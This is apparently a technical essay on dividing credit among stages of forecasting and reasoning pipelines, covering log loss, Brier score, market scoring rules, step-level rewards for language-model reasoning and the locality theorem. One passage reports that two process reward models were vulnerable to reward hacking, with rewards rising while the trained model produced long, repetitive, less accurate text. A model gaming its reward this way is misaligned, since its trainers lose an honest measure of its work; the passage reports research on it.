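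Combining good forecasts badly can shift credit to a later stage. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two reviewers who each report 0.25 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally likely. The true probability is 0 when both report 0.25, 1 when both report 0.75 and 0.5 when they disagree. Each reviewer is calibrated alone, but their average isn't, because it gives 0.25 to events that never happen and 0.75 to events that always do. If a pipeline starts with one reviewer and then averages in the second, the averaging stage gets credit for 0.072 nats. A later stage that corrects 0.25 to 0 and 0.75 to 1 gets credit for 0.144 nats, twice as much, although all the new information came from the second reviewer.

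Charpentier and Fernandes Machado apply the decomposition repeatedly to a pipeline whose stages are all calibrated and never discard information. Each stage's expected credit is the average divergence between its incoming and outgoing forecasts. Under log loss, this is the mutual information between the target and the stage's new evidence, given everything known before. Mutual information is the expected drop in log loss from using a signal as well as possible. Under the single-gap Brier score, the expected credit is the average squared change in the forecast, which is 0.16 when a calibrated forecast of 0.5 becomes a calibrated 0.9 or 0.1.

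The Brier result provides a simple check. The average squared change can be computed without knowing the true answers, and the actual credit can be computed on labelled questions. If the two differ by more than sampling error, at least one forecast is miscalibrated or a stage has lost information.

### Paying forecasters for improvements

Economists have used the same subtraction to set payments. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, wanted to combine the knowledge of many people into a single forecast. Asking each person separately leaves the problem of merging their answers, while an ordinary betting market needs enough traders to bet against each other. His market scoring rule keeps one public forecast that anyone may change. Whoever changes it from $r_{t-1}$ to $r_t$ receives, once the outcome $i$ is known,

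$$s_i(r_t) - s_i(r_{t-1})$$

where $s$ is a proper score, which is a proper loss with its sign reversed. The payment is therefore the forecaster's stage credit. A forecaster cannot alter the previous report, so the way to maximise the expected payment from a single report is to state one's true beliefs. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing.

The payments telescope because each forecaster in effect pays off the previous one. The sponsor therefore pays only for the difference between the first and last forecasts, however many people take part. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor's worst-case expected cost is the entropy of the starting forecast times a chosen scale. At $100 per nat, the four stages of the worked example would earn $18.23, $43.08, $36.77 and $18.23, for a total of $116.32. With a baseline of four equal probabilities, the sponsor could never pay more than $138.63.

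Credits can be negative, so Hanson requires forecasters to deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss. The verifier in the example gave B a probability of zero, so no finite deposit would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Setting a minimum probability above zero for each stage would solve this and keep its measured credits finite. Hanson also found an advantage of the logarithmic rule for conditional bets, which matters when a pipeline forecasts a category first and the exact value later.

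In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language model agents, mainly copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, traded in this kind of market. They traded in random order for three rounds on each of 50 questions. Each started with $100 and bet only when its stated confidence exceeded the current price. The agents tended to be all right or all wrong on the same question, far more often than if their errors had been independent. Ten reports from such agents contain much less information than ten independent ones, so later agents can earn little under a rule that pays for improvements. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a logarithmic market for evaluating language models in which traders can submit evidence as well as probabilities, making the reasons behind a price public too.

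### Rewards for individual reasoning steps

Developers can treat a single model's reasoning as a pipeline in which each step is a stage. They do this in training because rewarding each step gives the model more guidance than rewarding only the final answer. Many of these rewards subtract an earlier forecast from a later one, but they vary in which earlier forecast they subtract and in whether they use probabilities or their logarithms.

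*CIGPO* (2026) uses a very close variant of log-loss stage credit. It trains an agent that reads evidence over several turns and rewards each turn except the last with the change in the log probability of the true answer. A frozen reference model supplies the probabilities, so the scale stays fixed while the agent learns. The last turn gets a separate reward for how well the agent's answer matches the true one.

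*A$^2$TGPO* (2026) instead uses the change in the probability itself, adjusted for the answer's length and computed with the model being trained. The choice matters most when the true answer starts out unlikely. A step that raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.10 and one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 both score 0.05 by probability. By log probability, the first scores 0.693 nats and the second 0.054.

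*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) also used probabilities. It defined a step's reward as the change in the chance that a second model, the prover, would reach the correct answer if it continued from there. Using the trained model as its own prover would add nothing, because the training updates would be the same as those from rewarding the final answer alone. A very strong prover is no better, since it succeeds from good and bad steps alike. With suitable provers and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, search guided by these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among finished answers with an outcome reward model. Reinforcement learning with these rewards needed five to six times fewer samples. A plain probability is an improper loss when a stage reports its own forecast, but here the researchers estimated the probability by running the prover,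 so an exaggerated forecast could not raise a step's reward.

*Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain* (Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2026) uses logarithms to label reasoning steps automatically. Its simpler measure, information gain, is the log-likelihood of the true answer after step $i$ minus its log-likelihood before any reasoning. This works poorly for long answers such as programs, where one misplaced token can turn a correct answer into a wrong one with almost the same likelihood. The paper reports cases in which the measure rose steadily as the reasoning approached a wrong solution.

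Their improved measure samples many answers and compares the most likely correct one with the most likely wrong one:

$$\text{Net}_i = \max_{\text{correct } y} \log p_i(y) - \max_{\text{wrong } y} \log p_i(y)$$

Here $p_i(y)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$ after step $i$. The gain at step $i$ is $\text{Net}_i - \text{Net}_0$. Because both measures start from step 0, each value is a running total, and adding the values for all steps would count early progress repeatedly. The credit for step $i$ alone would be $\text{Net}_i - \text{Net}_{i-1}$. Royer and colleagues didn't need additive credits because they marked a step as good if its running total passed a threshold, then trained a process reward model on these labels.

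The training data contained about 233,000 problems and 1.49 million candidate answers. The table shows the average accuracy of different methods for choosing among several candidate answers, measured over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, databases and medicine.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 38.5% |
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
| Reward model trained on information gain | 60.3% |
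| Reward model trained on final outcomes only | 62.1% |
| Reward model trained on net information gain | 62.3% |

On these benchmarks, the step labels beat outcome labels, which mark whether the final answer was right, by only 0.2 points. The difference was larger on university physics problems from outside the training data, at 14.7% against 10.4%. Producing the step labels took about a seventh of the tokens that the most efficient earlier method needed.

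Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built additivity into the reward model. Their model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The probability $S_t$ that no step has gone wrong by step $t$ is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum of step rewards:

$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1-h_k), \qquad r_t = \log(1-h_t) = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1}$$

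If three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223. These add up to −1.022, which is the logarithm of 0.36, the probability that the whole solution is right. If the solution is correct, the rewards are log-loss stage credits, starting from certainty that nothing has gone wrong. This doesn't hold for a wrong solution, because its log loss depends on $1 - S_T$.

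With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples per problem, a search guided by this reward model solved 64.1% of MATH500 problems, compared with 61.1% for the best alternative. In reinforcement learning without access to correct answers, it had the highest accuracy on five of six benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME24, at 43.3% compared with 26.6%, a difference of only five problems out of 30. Two of the alternatives were vulnerable to reward hacking: rewards rose while the model being trained produced long, repetitive text and became less accurate. One likely reason the new reward model avoided this is that its step rewards are never positive, so extra steps cannot increase the total.

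An ablation by the same team shows that the final outcome constrains the sum of the step rewards but provides little information about how to divide it among the steps. The full training data marks the first wrong step in each failed solution. Without those marks, accuracy from choosing among 128 answers on MATH500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% of a majority vote. Using the marks on a tenth of the data raised it to 47.6%.

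Some rewards with similar names do not telescope to the total improvement. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the log probability of the true answer given retrieved documents with its log probability given random ones. This measures whether the retrieved documents were useful, but not how much they improved on the preceding forecast. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives zero both to steps that add nothing and to steps that do harm, so the rewards can sum to more than the net gain.

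Other rewards telescope but don't measure the loss removed. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) rewards each step for reducing the agent's uncertainty and proves that the rewards sum to the total reduction. But uncertainty can fall while the forecast gets worse, so rewarding confidence is safe only to the extent that the confidence is calibrated. In an example from *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.5, and its next token, chosen at random, moves that to either 0.9 or 0.1. Its entropy falls by 0.368 nats either way, but its expected log-loss credit is half the logarithm of 0.36, or −0.511 nats. If the model were calibrated, so that answers with a probability of 0.9 were right nine times in ten, its expected credit would equal the fall in entropy.

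### Estimating credits

We can estimate a stage's expected credit by scoring the forecasts before and after it on the same labelled questions and averaging the differences. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. Hard questions usually have high losses both before and after a stage, so taking the difference on each question cancels much of the shared variation. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

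For example, suppose a stage is scored on 400 questions, the losses before and after it both have a standard deviation of 1 nat, and their correlation is 0.8. A credit of 0.10 nats has a standard error of 0.032 if computed from paired differences, so it clearly differs from zero. Treating the two sets of losses as independent gives a standard error of 0.071, and the same credit could easily be due to chance.

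*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how much pairing helps when image models are tested before and after the images are altered. With digital corruptions, pairing reduced the variance of the change in accuracy to about a third of its unpaired value, which cuts the standard error by about 40%. For the probability given to the correct class, the variance fell to a fifth. Under the most extreme alterations, pairing cut the standard error for accuracy by less than 10%. Pairing should therefore help most for stages that adjust a forecast moderately and least for stages that replace it.

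Questions are often not independent, because several may concern the same text or a pipeline may score many candidates for one problem. Treating each as a separate observation makes the standard error too small. A simple remedy is to average the credits within each problem and treat problems as the observations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that estimates the shared variation within groups. The paper also covers comparisons of more than two systems, which suits a pipeline because the baseline and four stages are in effect five forecasters answering the same questions. The model assumes that every group is equally redundant. When some groups are much more redundant than others, an older formula that adds up the covariances directly is safer.

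The credits of neighbouring stages share a loss, so their errors are correlated. The standard error of the total should therefore be calculated from the differences between the first and last losses, not by adding up the stages' variances. Log-loss credits can also depend heavily on a few questions. If a stage gives one true answer a probability of one in a million, the loss on that question is 13.8 nats, which adds 0.035 nats to the average over 400 questions.

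Recalibration looks better than it is when it is fitted on the questions used to measure credit, so Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend using a separate set, or cross-fitting, where each question's correction comes from a fit that excluded it. Even then, recalibration can raise the loss. They fitted increasing recalibration curves on one part of a standard dataset of loan applicants and tested them on another. Log loss improved from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression, but rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest and from 0.52 to 0.75 for the average of the two models. The Brier scores barely changed, which suggests that the curves pushed a few probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Recalibration can never raise the expected loss if the true frequencies are known exactly, but a recalibration stage fitted on a limited sample can receive negative credit.

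### Accuracy, AUC and bits

Teams often report a verifier's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order leaves AUC unchanged, apart from ties, so a stage scored by AUC gets no credit for correcting its probabilities. That can be useful for measuring only how well a stage separates right from wrong answers.

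The AUC gains from successive stages add up to the total gain, as any successive differences do, but they do not measure information. Suppose half of all candidates are correct and a verifier passes 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Its AUC is 0.80, and it provides 0.278 bits of information about correctness. Adding a second verifier with the same rates and independent errors raises the AUC to 0.896 and the information to 0.461 bits. The second verifier accounts for 24% of the total AUC gain over chance but 40% of the information.

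Each stage's credit, in bits, is the average amount by which calibrated forecasts reduce log loss per candidate. AUC compares pairs of candidates, so unlike accuracy, it has no value for a single candidate and is not an average of individual credits.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* when dividing human preferences into parts. Their dataset has 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, covering 42 prediction tasks in seven fields from mathematics to humour. They compared three kinds of model. The first uses only checks that a program can run, the second adds criteria that a language model can judge from written descriptions, and the third learns from the full texts. They used the gaps between these models to estimate how much of a preference a program can check, how much can only be described, and how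 much can be learned only from examples.

The main results use AUC because it is easy to interpret. For upvotes on short stories, programs and written criteria together reached an AUC of 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Programs and written criteria therefore account for about 57% of the full model's AUC above chance (0.5), which may differ from their share of the information.

Spangher and colleagues therefore recomputed the results in bits. Mutual information follows a chain rule, so the information in two signals together equals the information in the first plus what the second adds once the first is known. They calibrated each model's scores with isotonic regression, fitting it on different groups of texts from those whose scores they converted, and calculated how much the calibrated forecasts reduced log loss. They then subtracted the apparent information that remained after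 shuffling the labels, because limited data can make even a useless score look slightly informative.

AUC and bits mostly agreed on rankings. They put the models in the same order in 40 of 47 datasets, and four of the seven exceptions were ties to within 0.005 bits. Their rankings of the datasets by how much programs could check had a correlation of 0.93. They differed more on the size of improvements. On a task of predicting which mathematics answers would win a bounty, criteria scored by the weakest language model had an AUC of 0.626, and those scored by the strongest had 0.696. The strongest model's margin above 0.5 was 1.6 times the weakest's, but its score in bits was 2.1 times as high, at 0.078 compared with 0.037. AUC would usually have been enough to decide which model was better, but calculating what fraction of the improvement came from one stage requires bits.

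## Scoring a stage only by the probability it gave the true answer

Log loss needs less data than the other losses. A stage's credit depends on two numbers, the probability of the true answer before the stage and the probability after it:

$$c_t = \log \frac{p_t(y)}{p_{t-1}(y)}$$

In the example with four candidates, the reward model raised the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.462. Its credit is ln(0.462/0.30) = 0.431 nats, regardless of how the generator spread the other 0.70 among the wrong answers. The Brier credit depends on that spread. It was 0.286 when the generator assigned 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 to the wrong answers, but it would have been 0.400 if the generator had put the whole 0.70 on B.

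Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, call a loss local if it evaluates a forecast only at the value that occurred. Expanding the squares in the Brier score shows why it isn't local:

$$\ell_{\text{Brier}}(p,y) = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_i p_i^2$$

The first two terms involve only the true answer, but alone they would be an improper loss that rewards overconfidence. The last term, which is larger for more concentrated forecasts, makes the loss proper, but it depends on the probability of every wrong answer.

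A team that wants to compute Brier credits from its logs therefore has to store one extra number per forecast, the sum of the squared probabilities. This is easy for multiple-choice questions but hard when there are too many possible answers to list. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives the example of a knockout tournament with 64 competitors, which can unfold in $2^{63}$ ways. To compute log loss, it is enough for a forecaster to give a probability for each of the 63 matches as it comes up, because the product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole tournament. Computing the Brier score requires a probability for each of the $2^{63}$ possible tournaments. The same problem arises with language models, because a model can report the probability of a particular text token by token, but nobody can list all the wrong texts.

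### The locality theorem

With three or more possible answers, every smooth loss that is both local and strictly proper has the form

$$s_i(p_i) = a_i - \lambda \log p_i, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to the true answer $i$. The number $\lambda$ sets the unit. The constant $a_i$ may depend on which answer is true, but not on the forecast. A stage credit compares two forecasts on the same true answer, so $a_i$ cancels. Anyone who wants credits from a smooth, strictly proper, local loss therefore has nothing left to choose except the unit.

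The usual reference is Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), which showed that designing an experiment to gain the most information is a special case of designing it to maximise expected utility. McCutcheon recounts that Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved an earlier version of the theorem in 1966, in work on educational tests where students assign probabilities to the possible answers. They noted that only log scoring makes a student's score depend solely on the probability given to the correct answer, but they thought it unusable in practice because a student who gave that answer zero probability would score minus infinity.

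The proof needs only a little calculus. Let $q_i$ be the true probabilities and $x_i$ the forecast, so that the expected loss is $\sum_i q_i s_i(x_i)$. Moving a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from answer $j$ to answer $i$ changes the expected loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon \left[ q_i s_i'(x_i) - q_j s_j'(x_j) \right]$$

If the loss is proper, no such move can help when the forecast is already the truth. The bracket must therefore be zero at $x = q$:

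$$q_i s_i'(q_i) = q_j s_j'(q_j)$$

Now fix $q_1$ at 0.1. The second probability can take any value between 0 and 0.9, because a third answer can have the remaining probability. Throughout that range, $q_2 s_2'(q_2)$ must equal $0.1\, s_1'(0.1)$, so it is constant. Choosing a smaller $q_1$ extends the range as close to 1 as we like, and the constant stays the same because the ranges overlap. The same argument works for every other answer. Calling the constant $-\lambda$ gives $s_i'(p) = -\lambda/p$, and integrating gives the formula above. Strict properness requires $\lambda$ to be positive. Conversely, every loss of this form with positive $\lambda$ is strictly proper, because its divergence is $\lambda$ times Kullback-Leibler divergence.

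The proof assumes that the loss has a derivative. McCutcheon shows that this assumption is unnecessary when the same function scores every answer and always falls as the true answer's probability rises. With three or more outcomes, strict properness then implies that the function is smooth.

### Why pass/fail verifiers are an exception

With two outcomes, no third answer can absorb the remainder. Fixing $q_1$ also fixes $q_2$ at $1 - q_1$, and the condition, with the same function for both outcomes, becomes

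$$p\, s'(p) = (1-p)\, s'(1-p)$$

This requires $p\,s'(p)$ to be symmetric around one half, which is a much weaker condition than being constant. The single-gap Brier score, $s(p) = (1-p)^2$, satisfies it because $p\,s'(p) = -2p(1-p)$ doesn't change when you swap $p$ and $1-p$. Log loss also satisfies it, since $p\,s'(p) = -1$.

Every loss for a yes-or-no target is local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. If the target is whether a particular draft is correct, both the Brier credit and the log-loss credit can be computed from the probabilities given to the true outcome before and after the stage. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either loss for a pass/fail verifier.

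Polson and Zantedeschi overlook this exception in their appendix proof. They derive the symmetric condition with two outcomes and conclude that $s'(p) = c/p$, which doesn't follow, as the Brier score shows. Using three outcomes in the same step easily repairs the gap. Their theorem also assumes two-step additivity, which the Brier score lacks, so the Brier score doesn't contradict the theorem itself.

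McCutcheon gives a stranger example of a loss that is possible with two outcomes. The loss is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true outcome, plus 3 if $p$ is below 1/3, or plus 1 if $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. It is strictly proper even though it jumps at 1/3 and 2/3. A verifier that raises $p$ from 0.40 to 0.65 gets a credit of 0.238, while one that raises it from 0.66 to 0.67 gets 1.007.

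The two-outcome formula becomes improper when applied to several candidates. Suppose a team scores forecasts only by $(1-p_y)^2$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true answer, on questions with three candidates whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.406, while reporting 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.400. A stage that only made the forecast overconfident would therefore earn credit.

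Another tempting method is to treat each candidate as its own yes-or-no question and add up the log losses. The total is proper, but no longer local:

$$-\log p_y - \sum_{i \ne y} \log(1 - p_i)$$

The second term depends on how the forecast spreads probability over the wrong answers. Two teams can therefore both report "log loss" for the same pipeline but calculate different credits, if one scores a single question with several answers and the other scores several questions with two answers each.

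### Benedetti's derivation from additivity

*Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* (Benedetti, 2010), a paper on weather forecasting, derives log loss from the requirements of additivity, locality and strict properness. Additivity here means that the scores for forecasts of separate events should add up to a score for the whole set. It is unrelated to the telescoping of score differences between successive forecasts of one target, which happens under every loss.

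To see how the requirements fit together, suppose a forecaster gives the same forecast $p$ on many occasions, and outcome $i$ occurs with frequency $f_i$. If the scores add and each depends only on the probability of what happened, the average score is $\sum_i f_i s(p_i)$. Strict properness requires this to be lowest when the forecast matches the frequencies. With three or more outcomes, the proof above then makes $s$ a logarithm. The excess over the lowest possible average is

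$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \log \frac{f_i}{p_i}$$

which is the relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the forecast, another name for Kullback-Leibler divergence. Benedetti bases the measure of forecast quality on this quantity.

Additivity is a stronger requirement if it also applies when the forecaster combines independent events into one. The probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities, so the score must satisfy $s(pq) = s(p) + s(q)$. The only continuous functions that do are multiples of the logarithm, and the proof doesn't require a third outcome. The single-gap Brier score doesn't satisfy the equation. If two events each have a forecast probability of 0.5 and both occur, each gets a score of 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The joint event has a probability of 0.25, which gives a score of 0.5625.

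For single yes-or-no events, Benedetti also describes the Brier score as a second-order approximation to log loss. The two agree well near even odds. If the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.6, the expected excess log loss is 0.0204 nats, and twice the squared gap between the probabilities is 0.0200. They can differ widely near certainty. With a true probability of 0.9 and a forecast of 0.999, the same quantities are 0.367 and 0.020. A verifier that makes many near-certain judgments can therefore get very different credit under the two losses, even though both are local.

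### When a correct rejection raises the Brier score

When a question has several candidate answers, the choice between a local and a nonlocal loss can determine whether a stage's credit is positive or negative. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and A is correct. A verifier correctly rejects C but gives no evidence for choosing between A and B. Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives 1/4 for A, 3/4 for B and 0 for C.

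Under log loss, the verifier's credit is ln(7/4) = +0.560 nats. Under the Brier score, its credit is −0.023, because the score worsens, rising from 54/49 = 1.102 to 18/16 = 1.125. The squared gaps for A and C shrink by 0.172 and 0.184, but B's grows by 0.379.

The philosophers Lewis and Fallis use these numbers in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, with three murder suspects instead of candidates, to argue that the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy. They propose a principle called Elimination, under which a forecast becomes more accurate if it lowers the probability of a false possibility to zero and keeps the ratios among the rest.

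They also extend the example to any number of false hypotheses, each starting with three times the probability of the true one. The table applies their formula to ten hypotheses as a verifier rejects the nine false ones one by one.

| Wrong candidates left | Probability of the true answer | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.036 | 3.332 | 1.033 |
| 6 | 0.053 | 2.944 | 1.047 |
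| 3 | 0.100 | 2.303 | 1.080 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 1.946 | 1.102 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.386 | 1.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Brier score, each of the first eight rejections gets negative credit, and the ninth gets credit for more than the whole improvement. Under log loss, the first eight get 1.946 of the 3.332 nats. If a different verifier had made each rejection, the Brier credits would make eight useful components look harmful. The anomaly doesn't occur when the starting probabilities are equal, but Lewis and Fallis point out that one piece of misleading evidence about the true answer can bring it back.

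A defender of the Brier score can reply, as with the verifier's negative CRPS credit earlier, that properness concerns only averages. If the verifier's probabilities of 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B are accurate, B is correct three times as often as A. The credit for the rejection is 0.406 whenever B is correct, and the average credit is then +0.299. Lewis and Fallis accept the point about averages but hold that a measure of accuracy should also score each case correctly.

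This reply is largely adequate for a team that averages credits over many questions. In the three-candidate example, the average Brier credit would become negative only if A were correct more than about 95% of the time, despite its forecast of 25%. The anomaly matters more to someone who reads the credits of individual runs or studies only the questions where the pipeline started out badly wrong.

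In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn (2018) responds to an earlier version of the same two philosophers' argument and defends the Brier verdict. Part of the response concerns false hypotheses that are close to the truth, but Dunn also rejects Elimination when no wrong answer is closer to the truth than another. Dunn argues that being certain of one false answer is worse than spreading the same probability over several, because the certain forecaster has committed fully to a specific falsehood. Rejecting C raises the probability of the true answer but also leaves three quarters of the probability on a single wrong answer.

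Lewis and Fallis grant that concentrating probability on one wrong answer can do harm. A move from 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 to 1/7, 6/7 and 0 is clearly bad, since A gains nothing. But they deny that this harm outweighs the gain when A and B grow by the same factor. Their disagreement with Dunn is about whether ratios or differences matter. In a more extreme case, the probabilities go from 0.001, 0.4995 and 0.4995 to 0.002, 0.998 and 0. The true answer's probability doubles, so the log-loss credit is about 0.69 nats. But that probability rises by only 0.001 while a wrong answer's rises by almost 0.5, so the Brier credit is about −0.50.

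Which score is more useful depends partly on what the pipeline does next. If it returns an answer only when its confidence exceeds 70%, it would have withheld its answer before rejecting C and would return the wrong answer B afterwards. The negative Brier credit then reflects real harm. If another verifier will check B next, removing C was progress.

The example is also weaker support for locality than it seems. Lewis and Fallis note that the spherical score, $1 - p_y/\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$, also satisfies Elimination. This score is strictly proper and gives the rejection a credit of 0.087, but it depends on every probability in the forecast. By contrast, adding the log losses of separate yes-or-no questions violates Elimination. If the probabilities go from 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13 to 1/7, 6/7 and 0, the total loss rises from 3.80 to 3.89 nats. A team that scores candidates one by one can therefore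 see the anomaly even if it uses only log losses. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park describes as somewhat hasty the conclusions that Fallis and Lewis draw from such principles.

McCutcheon argues for locality more directly. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands tails, so the possible outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails with another number. Amy gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and Beatrice gives them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Both gave heads the same probability, but Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so this nonlocal loss penalises Amy for her forecast of a die roll that never happened. Dunn's view implies that the spread of her error matters anyway, but that is harder to accept here than in the example of the rejected candidate, because all of Amy's extra loss comes from that untested forecast.

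### Selten's case for the quadratic score

Four other axioms, published by the economist Reinhard Selten in 1998, lead to the Brier score instead. Renaming the outcomes should not change a score, and neither should adding an outcome with zero probability. The true probabilities should be the unique best forecast. The fourth axiom, neutrality, requires that forecasting $p$ when $q$ is true give the same divergence as forecasting $q$ when $p$ is true. Only the quadratic score, which is the Brier score up to scale, satisfies all four. Log loss satisfies the first three but not neutrality.

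Selten argued for neutrality on grounds of fairness. If one of two theories is right and we don't know which, the measure of how wrong the other is should be the same whichever theory is right. He also objected that log loss is too sensitive to small probabilities. Two almost identical forecasts can differ by any amount in expected loss, and there is usually no good theoretical reason to choose a probability of $10^{-5}$ over $10^{-10}$.

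McCutcheon replies that very rare events contribute little on average. If an event has a true probability of $10^{-5}$ and the forecast gives it $10^{-10}$, the expected excess log loss is about 0.0001 nats. This answers the objection for averages over very large samples, but on a question where the event occurs, the forecast's log loss is still 11.5 nats higher than if it had given the true probability.

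McCutcheon's argument against neutrality uses two independent events, A with a true probability of 1/4 and B with a true probability of 1/2. One forecaster gives A a probability of 1/2, and another gives B a probability of 1/4. Under neutrality, these errors count as equal. Suppose each forecaster also gives the other event its true probability and knows that the events are independent. The table shows the expected excess loss for the misjudged event alone and for the four combinations of A and B.

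| Forecaster's error | Log loss, one event | Log loss, four combinations | Brier score, one event | Brier score, four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A 1/2 instead of 1/4 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Gives B 1/4 instead of 1/2 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.0781 |

Adding a correct forecast leaves the log-loss figures unchanged. Under the Brier score, both errors shrink and are no longer equal. The Brier score therefore rates the forecasters equally only if the two events aren't scored together. Log loss always rates them differently, but the comparison doesn't depend on how the question is framed. This matters less to someone who always scores the same set of outcomes.

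Dunn reports a more recent version of the symmetry argument, in which Richard Pettigrew defends the Brier score on the ground that we have no intuition about whether to measure distance from the forecast to the truth or from the truth to the forecast. Dunn replies that lacking an intuition is no evidence that the two distances are equal. In a stage credit, one side of the comparison is always a forecast and the other is always a definite outcome, so the reverse comparison never arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two further sets of axioms that single out the Brier score, both from 2010. A uniqueness theorem is only as persuasive as its axioms, and this is equally true of a theorem that assumes locality.

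### When the true answer's probability is not enough

Noisy labels can make even log loss nonlocal. Suppose a grader records A as the correct answer in 90% of cases where A is correct, 20% where B is correct, and none where C is correct. Bröcker and Smith suggest converting the forecast of the true value into a forecast of the observation and scoring that. A forecast of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.53 that the grader records A. Swapping the probabilities of B and C lowers this probability to 0.47. If the grader does record A, the losses are 0.635 and 0.755 nats, although both forecasts gave A the same probability. The new loss is still proper but may not be strictly proper, because different forecasts of the truth can imply the same forecast of the label.

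A second difficulty is computing the normaliser, $Z$. After a reward model reweights a forecast, the log-loss credit is $r_y - \log Z$, and $Z$ requires a sum over every possible answer. Locality means that the loss depends only on the true answer's normalised probability, but computing that probability still requires the sum. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* shows that no useful proper loss can depend on the true answer's unnormalised weight alone.

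The same paper describes proper losses that avoid the normaliser by also using the weights of a few neighbouring answers. Suppose a pipeline must say which of 20 functions in a program contain bugs. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and two are neighbours if they differ in one function. Let $w_y$ be the unnormalised weight of the true combination and $w_k$ the weight of the neighbour that differs from it in function $k$. A method called ratio matching uses the loss

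$$\sum_k \left( \frac{w_k}{w_y + w_k} \right)^2$$

Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the score, so the normaliser does not need to be computed, and the calculation needs 21 weights instead of more than a million. Each term is a single-gap Brier score for one function, given the truth about the others. Using log loss for each term instead gives the pseudo-likelihood. Both scores are strictly proper if every combination has a positive probability.

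Suppose there are two functions, and the true combination has weight 6 while its neighbours have weights 2 and 3. The ratio-matching loss is (2/8)² + (3/9)² = 0.174. If a stage doubles the true combination's weight, the loss falls to (2/14)² + (3/15)² = 0.060, so the stage's credit is 0.113. These credits telescope like any others, but they can miss real progress. Suppose the combination that is wrong about both functions has weight 9. Removing it would raise the true combination's probability from 0.30 to 0.545, for a credit of 0.598 nats under log loss. The credit under ratio matching would be zero, because the removed combination isn't a neighbour of the true one.

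For numerical targets, derivatives take the place of neighbours. The paper summarises two studies from 2012, one by Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen and one by Ehm and Gneiting, of losses that may use the forecast's density at the true value and a finite number of its derivatives there. Every proper loss of this kind is a linear combination of log loss and a loss that needs the density only up to a constant factor. The best-known example of the second kind is the Hyvärinen score, which for a density $f$ is

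$$(\log f)''(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left( (\log f)'(y) \right)^2$$

An unknown constant factor in $f$ adds a constant to $\log f$, and differentiating removes it. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score at the true value $y$ is $-1/\sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^4)$. Suppose the mean is 10, the true value is 11, and a stage reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1. The score falls from −0.219 to −0.5, a credit of 0.281. The log-loss credit for the same change is 0.318 nats, but calculating it from unnormalised densities requires the normalising constants of both forecasts.

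## Adding the scores of a coarse stage and a fine stage

Some pipelines divide a question between stages. For example, one stage picks the file that contains a bug and the next picks the function within it, or one model writes a plan and another writes the steps. A team may want to score each stage on its own part of the question and add the scores.

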